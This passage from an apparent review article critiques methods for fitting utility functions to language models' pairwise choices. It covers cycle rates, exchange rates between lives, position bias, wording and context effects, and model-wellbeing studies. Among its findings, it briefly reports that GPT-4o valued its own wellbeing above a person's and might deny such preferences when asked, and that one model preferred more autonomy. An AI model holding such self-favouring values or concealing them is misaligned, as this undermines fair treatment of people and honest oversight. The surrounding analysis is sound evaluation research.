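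This procedure predicted choices better than random sampling with the same number of questions. But it mostly asks about close calls, so the estimated distance between two very different outcomes, such as the kayak and the asteroid, is largely a sum of many small gaps. The Thurstonian model assumes that gaps add up this way. An optional last step adds the fit's confident predictions for unasked pairs to the data and fits again. This adds no new evidence about the language model's preferences.

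### What low cycle rates and high accuracy can show

All the measures of coherence improved with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models chose more decisively, their choices contained fewer cycles, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples were cyclic.

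Decisiveness alone is weak evidence of coherence, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gave an arbitrary but fixed answer to every question would be perfectly decisive, yet a quarter of its triples would be cyclic.

A low rate of cycles is better evidence, but the rate also depends on how different the outcomes are. Almost any chooser will prefer the poverty reduction to the kayak and the kayak to the asteroid. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into grades of equal size, always prefers the higher grade, and chooses at random within a grade. Three outcomes can then form a cycle only if they are all in the same grade.

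| Number of grades | Cyclic triples | Accuracy of the best utilities on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.98% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 95% |

With five grades, the rate of cycles is already below 1 per cent, even though the model has no preferences among the 100 outcomes in each grade. The published rate therefore rules out generally disordered preferences, but it does not show whether the models rank similar outcomes. A harder test would count cycles only among outcomes with similar utilities.

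In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the method, all 28 fits reached the required 85 per cent held-out accuracy. A five-grade model would also reach it if the researchers drew the held-out pairs at random, but it would do worse if they used the selection rule in *Utility Engineering*, which targets close calls.

Accuracy also ignores the strength of a preference, because it treats each choice probability as a win or a loss. If a model picks one outcome 95 per cent of the time and the fit predicts 55 per cent, the prediction counts as correct. But the divergence between those two probabilities is 0.59 bits, more than the 0.53 bits that a Bradley-Terry fit loses on the 90 per cent cycle described earlier. High accuracy is much stronger evidence for the order of the utilities than for the distances between them, and some of the most striking published results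 depend on those distances.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activations encode its utilities. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility when the model processed that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as freely fitted utilities did. The activations for an outcome therefore contain information about how the model will rank it, even when the alternative is absent from the input. But a probe could succeed by detecting how pleasant a description sounds, so its accuracy does not show that the model uses this information to choose.

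Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. Some of this convergence would appear even if the underlying preferences stayed the same, because random error lowers the correlation between two sets of utilities and the smaller models' choices fit a utility less well.

### Lotteries and means to an end

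The lottery experiments test the distances more directly. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility to each from the model's choices. They compared each fitted utility with the lottery's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

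Checking whether a lottery's fitted utility equals the expected utility of its outcomes requires more than a ranking, because the result depends on the spacing between utilities. If two outcomes have fitted utilities of 2 and 0 and an even chance of either has a fitted utility of 1, the spacing inferred from inconsistent answers agrees with the spacing inferred from gambles. This agreement was better in more capable models, although an average error can hide large discrepancies for particular lotteries.

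Some lotteries had no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. Across models, the correlation between MMLU scores and the error on such lotteries was −0.68. These errors could come from inconsistent utilities or from inconsistent beliefs about who is likely to win.

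Another experiment tested whether models value some states as a means to others. Each of its 20 scenarios had two starting states and two final states, with a stated probability of reaching each final state from each starting state. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, their utilities should equal averages of the values attached to the final states, weighted by those probabilities. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This makes it less likely that the calculation would have fitted just any set of utilities.

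### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* depend entirely on the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes involving different numbers of lives from different countries, fitted a utility to each outcome, and then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, b is the fitted utility of one life, and a measures how much utility rises with N. Every tenfold increase in N adds 2.3a to the utility, whether from 1 life to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

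Two quantities count as equal when their curves give the same utility. If the United States and Japan have the same slope a, setting the two utilities equal gives

N(US) / N(Japan) = exp( (b(Japan) − b(US)) / a )

For GPT-4o, the calculation gave rates of roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. In a comparison using quality-adjusted life years, GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

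A weak preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose, for example, that a is 0.2 for both countries, all the variances are 1, and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life. The exchange rate is then exp(0.46/0.2), or about 10 to 1. But when the numbers of lives are equal, the model would choose the Japanese lives with probability Φ(0.46/√2), or about 63 per cent.

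The rate is so high because this model barely responds to the number of people saved. With a slope of 0.2, it would also save ten Americans over one only 63 per cent of the time. The next table keeps the utility gap between the two countries at 0.46 and varies the slope.

| Slope a | One Japanese life over one American life | Ten American lives over one | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 56% | 99 to 1 |
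| 0.2 | 63% | 63% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 79% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 63% | 95% | 1.6 to 1 |

The preference between countries is the same in every row, so a large exchange rate can reflect indifference to the number of people as much as bias between nationalities. Consistently choosing one nationality 63 per cent of the time would still be unequal treatment, but the size of that preference is easier to judge from the choice probability than from an exchange rate of 10 to 1.

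The exponential also magnifies errors. In the invented case, changing the utility gap by 0.1 in either direction moves the rate to 6 or 16. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any item whose utilities had a mean squared error above 0.05 around its curve. At that limit, an item's utilities would typically be 0.22 from the curve, a threefold difference in the number of lives in the invented case.

If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are compared. Suppose Japan's slope is 0.3 in the invented case and everything else stays the same. One Japanese life is still worth 10 American lives, but ten Japanese lives are worth about 315. Mazeika and colleagues combined conversions in both directions into a single reciprocal rate, which hides any such variation. A simple check would be to ask the model to choose between 10 American lives and one Japanese life. If the rate is correct, its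 answers should split evenly.

The wording of the question also complicates the moral interpretation. The model is shown each outcome as an observation and must choose which one implies a better state of the world. News that people in a poor country survived a serious illness might suggest that medical care there has improved, which would be good beyond the lives themselves. The model could prefer that news without valuing one person's life above another's.

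### Education and wellbeing

Other researchers have applied the method to narrower subjects. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, started from 48 teaching principles developed with a panel of 23 experts and wrote three scenarios for each, one following the principle, one neutral and one contradicting it. GPT-5.1 then chose one scenario from each of the 10,296 possible pairs of these 144 scenarios, five times in each order. Because the design covered every pair equally, the choice of pairs could not distort the ranking.

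Of 10,000 sampled triples, 22 (0.22 per cent) were cyclic. The fitted utilities agreed with 92.79 per cent of the majority choices, but this is not held-out accuracy, because Autenrieth used the same choices to fit the utilities. Overfitting is probably modest with so many pairs.

Some of the comparisons were easy. The highest utility, 6.62, went to automatic adaptation for visually impaired students, and the lowest, −9.65, to presenting Western culture as superior. But if GPT-5.1 had only sorted the scenarios into their three types and chosen arbitrarily within each type, about 2.7 per cent of triples would have been cyclic, and the fit would have matched about 85 per cent of choices. The actual results are better, so the utilities also capture distinctions within the types.

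Autenrieth also concluded that GPT-5.1 prioritizes the emotional side of teaching, on which the experts disagreed, because scenarios on that topic won 60 per cent of their comparisons. This average is hard to interpret because each topic includes scenarios that contradict its principles. A model that strongly supports a principle will reject the contrary scenario more often, which lowers the topic's average. Comparing only the supportive scenarios would give a clearer measure of priority.

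Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used the method in *AI Wellbeing* to study whether models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them. As Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*, the experimenters gave each of 56 models two conversations, formatted as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". A Thurstonian fit predicted 84.6 per cent of the choices, and linear probes on 12 open-weight models predicted 82.9 per cent.

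The models also rated single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the fitted utilities, and the two agreed more closely in more capable models. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that, among leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest wellbeing and Grok 4.20 the highest. Pairwise choices cannot establish the zero point needed to call an experience good or bad, so Ren and colleagues used another technique to locate it.

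Williams objects that these experiments do not distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from role-play, preferences, value judgements or beliefs about feelings. A model could answer consistently by judging which conversation would please a typical helpful assistant. Its answers would fit a utility just as well whether or not it had any internal state resembling pleasure, so the coherence of the utilities does not show what they measure.

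### Decisiveness as a sign of damage

Some researchers use the fit to check whether further training has disturbed a model's preferences. They compute μ-decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs of items, where P is the fitted choice probability. It is 0 if the fit predicts an even split for every pair and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. For example, it is 0.65 if one item in every pair has about an 83 per cent chance of being chosen.

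*your model organisms might be fried* (2026), by a team at Arcadia Alignment, applied this measure to "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a fault in order to study it. Decisiveness generally rose with capability among ordinary models, though not consistently among the most capable. It fell sharply in most of the model organisms, even when they kept their scores on knowledge tests.

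*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compares two ways of training a model on invented documents to give it a new belief or habit. Developers can train the finished chatbot directly, or they can use grafting, which means training its earlier, pre-trained version and adding the resulting change to the chatbot. The table shows μ-decisiveness multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted |
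|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Grafting preserved more decisiveness in all three models, although the DeepSeek figures come from a single training run. The first column shows that size alone does not determine decisiveness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, four times as many as Llama-3.3-70B, but was much less decisive before the extra training.

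μ-decisiveness is calculated from fitted probabilities, so it can fall for several reasons. A model would score near zero if it had become indifferent, or if it always chose the first option and the experimenters had balanced the order. A cycle in which each item beats the next 90 per cent of the time would also score zero, even though the model has a strong preference within each pair. The same cycle would score 0.8 if the calculation used the observed choices.

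Additional questions can separate these explanations. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) fits utilities to 12,500 comparisons, then repeats 500 pairs in the opposite order, checks 1,000 triples for cycles, and asks 500 questions in a negative form. If decisiveness falls, the researchers can check whether order effects, cycles or inconsistent answers across wordings have increased.

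### Rankings of people, companies and tasks

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2026) extended the approach to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model gives a brief reason, then chooses between prominent people, companies or countries in answer to questions such as which person it trusts more to do the right thing.

The method differs from that of *Utility Engineering*. According to the Center for AI Safety, the experimenters ask about every pair only once in each order and fit a Bradley-Terry model. They convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

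With two answers per pair, an item can win both, one or neither. The data for a single pair therefore cannot distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one, and the Elo gaps depend on results against many opponents. If a model always followed one fixed ranking, no finite scores would fit its answers best. The experimenters also drop refusals. If a model refuses mainly when asked to compare controversial people, its ranking of those people rests on fewer and perhaps unrepresentative comparisons.

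The dashboard's data files give separate scores for each question, so readers can check whether a person who ranks high on trust also ranks high on welcome influence.

Developers have also begun to measure models' preferences. Anthropic assessed model welfare in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. *Task Preferences*, a summary of one part of that assessment, reports that Anthropic compared preferences over 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models tested, the best predictors of preference were a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more autonomy.

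These correlations describe broad tendencies and do not test whether a single utility fits a model's choices. A model could prefer difficult tasks on average and still choose in cycles among tasks of similar difficulty.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test that a coarse ranking is less likely to pass. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by changing one relevant feature. They had people and another language model check these "ladders" and kept 100. They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

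If a model prefers each version of an outcome to the next worse one, its chance of choosing the outcome over a given statement should never fall as the outcome improves. The share of seven-point curves that met this condition ranged from 10 to 80 per cent across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two versions directly, they recognised the better one 97 per cent of the time on average.

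A reversal can occur without a preference cycle. Suppose a model picks the better version over the original 99 per cent of the time, the original over an unrelated statement 95 per cent of the time, and the better version over that statement only 90 per cent of the time. The majority choices form a ranking, but the probabilities violate moderate stochastic transitivity. Even a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome could not reproduce them exactly.

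The pass rate can also be too strict or too lenient. A curve that falls from 50 to 48 per cent at one step fails, while a curve that stays at zero passes even though the improvements had no effect. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also tested each curve for a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
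| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a significant trend, and its average curve was notably flat. It may therefore have passed partly because its choices were so firm that improving the outcome didn't change them. The GLM base model had the opposite pattern, responding to most of the improvements but with many small reversals.

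Although the language model's choices often reversed between neighbouring versions, a statistical model predicted held-out choices well using only the version's position on the ladder and the identity of the comparison statement. Given one case where the language model chose the ladder outcome and one where it did not, the statistical model gave the first a higher probability 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the researchers shuffled the positions.

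Ajayi and colleagues found no consistent improvement with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher pass rate than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. This does not directly contradict the trend in *Utility Engineering*, because that paper covered a much wider range of model sizes and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Reasoning raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

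## Experiments on language models: changing the wording, order and context

A utility fitted to answers under one question template describes the model, and not just the template, only if it still holds when the template changes. A typing error or a swap of the two options leaves the choice as it was, so a consistent chooser should pick the same option as before. If a change alters the choice itself, for example by adding that somebody dies, a different answer may be sensible. Much of the dispute over language models' utilities concerns changes between these two kinds.

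### The checks in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their elicitation on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with five kinds of change to the prompt. They translated the questions from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They reworded the question, for example to "Which of these choices would you select?" They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the questions after long logs from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks unrelated to the outcomes.

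For each change, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the old and new utilities, which is 1 if plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The correlations were all high. For the software logs, they also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points in the logs and found almost no drift.

The baseline was a set of random utilities, which any model will beat if it ranks the asteroid below the kayak under both wordings. Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* gives a better sense of scale. When a model answered in the role of various politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. The correlation can therefore fall well below 1, but it can also be as high as 0.98 for two different people.

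Another weakness of the label test is that even a model with a strong bias towards some labels would pass if the test averaged answers over both orders, as the main experiments do. Averaging cancels out a bias towards the letter A, for example, before the correlation is calculated. Such biases are common. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study of 43 models that found a bias towards "A" even with the options in random order, and another study that found labels matter more than positions.

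### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose 50 outcomes fall into five groups of ten, from disasters to great benefits. A new wording keeps the groups in order but shuffles the ten outcomes within each group at random. The variance of the ranks 1 to 50 is 208.25, and the variance within a group of ten neighbouring ranks is 8.25, so the expected rank correlation between the two wordings is

1 − 8.25 / 208.25 ≈ 0.96

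Within each group, the two rankings agree no more often than expected by chance. But only 225 of the 1,225 pairs lie within a group, and the correlation mostly reflects the wide gaps between groups.

Pearson correlation also ignores scale. If a new wording halves every utility difference, the correlation between the old and new utilities is still exactly 1. But in a Thurstonian model with variances of 1, an option that was chosen over another 92 per cent of the time would now be chosen 76 per cent of the time.

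Exchange rates between lives depend on small differences in utility, such as the one between an American and a Japanese life. A high correlation across 500 outcomes as varied as kayaks and asteroids is weak evidence that those differences are stable.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Swapping the order of the options is the clearest example of a change that keeps the meaning, yet it often changes which outcome a model chooses. On pairs where they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when the question forces them to choose. They offer two pieces of evidence.

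In many models, averaging over both orders of the options makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money.

| Sum offered | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | The car in both orders |
| $3,000 | Option A in both orders |
| $10,000 | The money in both orders |

Averaging over the two orders improves the fit whether the order effect comes from indifference or plain position bias. A bonus for the first position adds variation that no utilities can explain, and averaging removes it. If a model answers A to every question, averaging produces an exact tie for every pair. Equal utilities then fit the averaged data perfectly, although the answers contain no information about preferences. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which tried to estimate what models would pay for various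 features, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option.

The car example is better evidence, because a model with only a position bias would have answered A all six times, whereas GPT-4o's answers clearly depended on the amount of money. But a model with a weak preference and a strong position bias would also be expected to answer this way. Suppose the car's advantage over $3,000 is 1 in log odds and the first position adds 3. The model then picks the car 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, close to a tie, whereas without the position bias it would be 73 per cent. If the first position adds 6 instead, the average falls to 50.3 per cent.

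Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models the same investment portfolio as both option A and option B, so the models had no reason to choose one over the other. Their index is 1 if a model splits its answers evenly between the two labels and 0 if it always gives the same label. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o (0.009) and Claude 4.6 Sonnet (0.000). So models that have no reason to choose usually settle on one label. The argument in *Utility Engineering* depends on the converse, that a model which settles on one label has no reason to choose.

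Whether the converse holds depends on whether the position bonus shrinks as the options diverge. For Qwen3-14B, the index implies a bonus of roughly 7.6 in log odds, while each extra percentage point of expected return adds only about 0.63. If the bonus were the same for every pair, it would outweigh a difference of up to about 12 percentage points in annual return, so "always A" would not imply indifference. Buchanan and Foster report, however, that the bias matters only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so. If so, the bonus must shrink as the options diverge, and "always A" would be a fairly good sign of a near tie. The willingness-to-pay study found a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which showed little order bias between options that differed in price and features.

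Order effects look worse in other tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models chose between texts written by people and by language models. The order of the texts decided the choice for between 8 and 84 per cent of the items in a run, with a median of 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another run of the same test on the same day. If choosing by position were a convention for expressing indifference, this rate should have been steadier.

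Researchers can remove the position bonus without turning weak preferences into ties. Buchanan and Foster average the log odds, rather than the choice probabilities, over the two orders. In the car example this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the correct value. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language-model judges, fits a separate order term for each judge alongside the Bradley-Terry scores. Neither approach can recover much when a model answers "A" ten times out of ten, because the estimated log odds are then infinite. Reading the probabilities directly from the model helps.

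A finer version of the car experiment could also distinguish between the two explanations. If GPT-4o answered A in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500, it could not be indifferent between the car and all three sums, assuming it prefers more money to less. The width of that range would measure the position bias in dollars.

### Offering a neutral answer

A more direct approach is to offer the model a neutral option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries used in the exchange-rate experiment. It answered "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without one.

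This result complicates both sides' arguments. Khan and colleagues compared each pair in both orders, so if GPT-4o was indifferent and expressed this by always choosing the same label, its forced answers should have cancelled out and given the countries equal ratings. They did not. GPT-4o may have weak preferences between countries that the midpoint let it avoid stating, since developers train chatbots to treat nationalities equally. Or it may have no preference, and the forced answers may reflect some other association with the countries' names. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also measured average ratings, not exchange rates, so it doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure.

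### Stating who dies

In an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, a reader who had rerun part of the experiment with the released code tried rewording the questions to state what happens to both groups. The original question might ask whether the model prefers a world where 600 Christians recover from a terminal illness or one where 500 Muslims do, without mentioning what happens to the other group. In the reader's version, 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die under option A, and 500 Muslims survive and 600 Christians die under option B.

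GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups was the same under both wordings. Across the three countries, the logarithms of the two sets of rates have a correlation above 0.99, so a check like the one in *Utility Engineering* would not have detected the difference.

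The reader found the same weakening in GPT-4o-mini. Oddly, the model also gave a probability of 68 per cent to receiving $30 over saving a Muslim who would otherwise die from a terminal illness, when the money was listed second. With the options swapped, it almost always saved the life. When the money option also included a Muslim's death and the other option also included receiving $0, the model chose the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time in either order. The 68 per cent figure is unreliable, because later runs of the same prompt gave probabilities ranging from about 60 per cent for the money to about 90 per cent for the life, and Mazeika got more than 95 per cent for the life.

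Asked why it chose the $30, GPT-4o-mini described the money as a tangible benefit and gave no sign of thinking that someone would die as a result. The reader concluded that the models were judging which piece of news they would rather hear, not deciding who should live. On that reading, a preference between countries can be innocent. For example, news that an American has recovered from malaria also reveals that an American caught it, which is rare and worrying.

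Mazeika replied that the wording was deliberate because the model was supposed to evaluate the state of the world that each observation implies. Spelling out the deaths describes different states, he said, so the utilities need not match. He added that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so a recovery reveals little else about a country, and that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original question had made little difference. Another commenter objected that a person forced to answer such a question might pick an option unrelated to what they would really do. Mazeika answered that forced choice is a standard method in behavioural economics and that random-utility models represent indifference correctly. He agreed that the language models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

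The first reply explains the change in the numbers, but if the question was about news, the answers do not show that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten Christian lives for one atheist life, as *Utility Engineering* puts it. The second reply seems to conflict with the first. If the original question already made clear that only one group would survive, stating the deaths should not have cut the American rate from 6.2 to 1.7. The defence of forced choice depends on the claim about order effects, because averaging yields a tie only if the model's arbitrary answers cancel out.

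Still, the reframed rates do not prove that the national preferences became weaker. The new wording gives each number of people twice, which may make the model respond more strongly to numbers. As the previous section explained, that would lower the exchange rate even if the preference between countries stayed the same. The choice probabilities for equal numbers of lives would show whether the preference weakened, but the reader reported only the rates.

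### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Larger studies compare the effects of several kinds of change with the variation that occurs when the prompt stays the same. In one, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then gave one of five verdicts, such as "narrator at fault" or "no one at fault".

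| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| Surface edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as "everyone I talked to agrees" | 10.8% |
| Rewriting in a different narrative style | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

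The last three rows come from 100 unaltered posts. Surface edits changed the models' judgments no more than repeating the unedited question did. The persuasive additions supply new evidence, so some change may be reasonable. The changes did not always favor the narrator. For example, adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

The third kind of edit, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva call a shift in point of view, kept the facts and changed 24 per cent of verdicts. The original posts are already in the first person, yet rewriting them in the first person without the forum's slang changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for rewriting them in the third person. Most of the effect therefore seems to come, not from the point of view, but from removing signs that the post came from the forum, where readers usually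 side with the narrator, and from using a different evaluation prompt for each style.

Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers normally put them, changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 per cent of Claude's, even though the wording of the dilemma stayed the same. The 55 per cent for free-form answers is harder to interpret, because another model had to sort the advice into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same job agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Reasoning models were not much steadier, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts across a similar set of prompts.

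Verdicts changed most often in close cases. Edits to the posts changed 54 per cent of "no one at fault" verdicts and 9 per cent of "other person at fault" verdicts. Utilities are also most sensitive to wording when options are nearly tied, so the average stability of a set of questions depends heavily on how many of them are easy.

Paraphrasing the phrases that express a value can have little effect on newer models' decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) isolated such phrases in medical cases, such as a patient's wishes, and paraphrased them at five levels of intensity. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual decision less than 9 per cent of the time at every level, compared with 3 per cent when given the identical case again. The pooled difference was not significant.

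The format of the answers often matters more than the wording of the case. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' answers stayed fairly consistent when a question ended in a colon instead of a question mark, but were less consistent when the answer options were reversed. Khan and colleagues reversed the options on 180 opinion questions and separately asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Both changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' human respondents. When models rated job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

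### The same question inside a task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested contexts that might matter to the choice, unlike the irrelevant software logs in *Utility Engineering*. It gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same pairwise choices as bare questions and while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing.

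In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, the most sensitive of the open-weight models, 22 of 60 tests showed a significant difference between two contexts. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the sampling temperature did so in 8 of 150. Neither rate is clearly higher than the one in twenty expected by chance.

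The second experiment fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes, comparing every pair in both orders. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96, the same as in the example of the five shuffled groups, but outcomes moved less, by about 2.5 places on average against 3.3 in the example. Even so, 60.8 per cent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. Rankings of human lives were among the least stable, and rankings of world events such as nuclear war were among the most stable. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other contexts.

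Trhlik and colleagues also set the utility of "no change" to zero and used the ratio of two outcomes' utilities as an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of context, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect, and ratios become unstable when a utility is close to zero. Rates from two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

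A task can change what counts as a good answer, which a paraphrase does not. A model writing a video script might pick the country that viewers would find more exciting, without any change in its own ranking. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Leaving out the context does not avoid the problem. The bare question, which *Utility Engineering* used, gave rankings that differed more from the rest than those from any other context except Reddit.

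## Experiments on language models: one ordering or several

A language model often gives different answers to the same question even when the wording, order and context stay fixed. The fits described so far treat this variation as noise around one set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a language model behaves as if it had several rankings and used different ones for different answers. Each answer could then follow a consistent ranking even if the overall choices were intransitive, as with Condorcet's voters.

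The study covered seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks call for a judgement: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a driverless car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. The other two tasks have correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, with the items in both orders and the question worded four ways.

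### Measuring violations of the strong form

Chawla and colleagues first measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by Borda score and, for every set of three, calculated how far the first item's win rate against the third fell below the higher of two other rates, the first's against the second and the second's against the third. If those two rates are 80 and 70 per cent, and the first beats the third 75 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 5 percentage points. They then averaged the shortfall over all triples, counting zero where there was none.

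Sampling error alone produces some shortfalls, so the researchers needed a baseline. They fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between two items' Borda scores. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell as the difference grew, which ensures that the predicted win rates satisfy the strong form. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and calculated the average shortfall in each.

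The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. The excess persisted when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling over wordings or orders cannot fully explain it. Its size varied widely. For the pedestrians, the median excess across the eight combinations was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B and 2.6 for GPT-OSS 20B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points, but still statistically significant.

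An excess that small may come from the baseline. In a Bradley-Terry model, win rates depend on differences in scores, and the same difference produces a smaller gap in Borda scores near the ends of a wide scale. The baseline is therefore only approximate when some items are far better than others, as with New York and a small city.

The labels are a more serious problem. Each option is labelled with a random letter, but the published procedure draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model tends to choose K over T, the item labelled K has an advantage in that pair in either order. These advantages differ from pair to pair, so they can violate the strong form and even create a cycle. Swapping the order does not cancel them, but drawing new letters for every question would.

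### A mixture of Bradley-Terry orderings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores. For each answer, the language model is assumed to draw ordering k with probability π_k. It then guesses at random with probability α_k and otherwise follows that ordering's scores:

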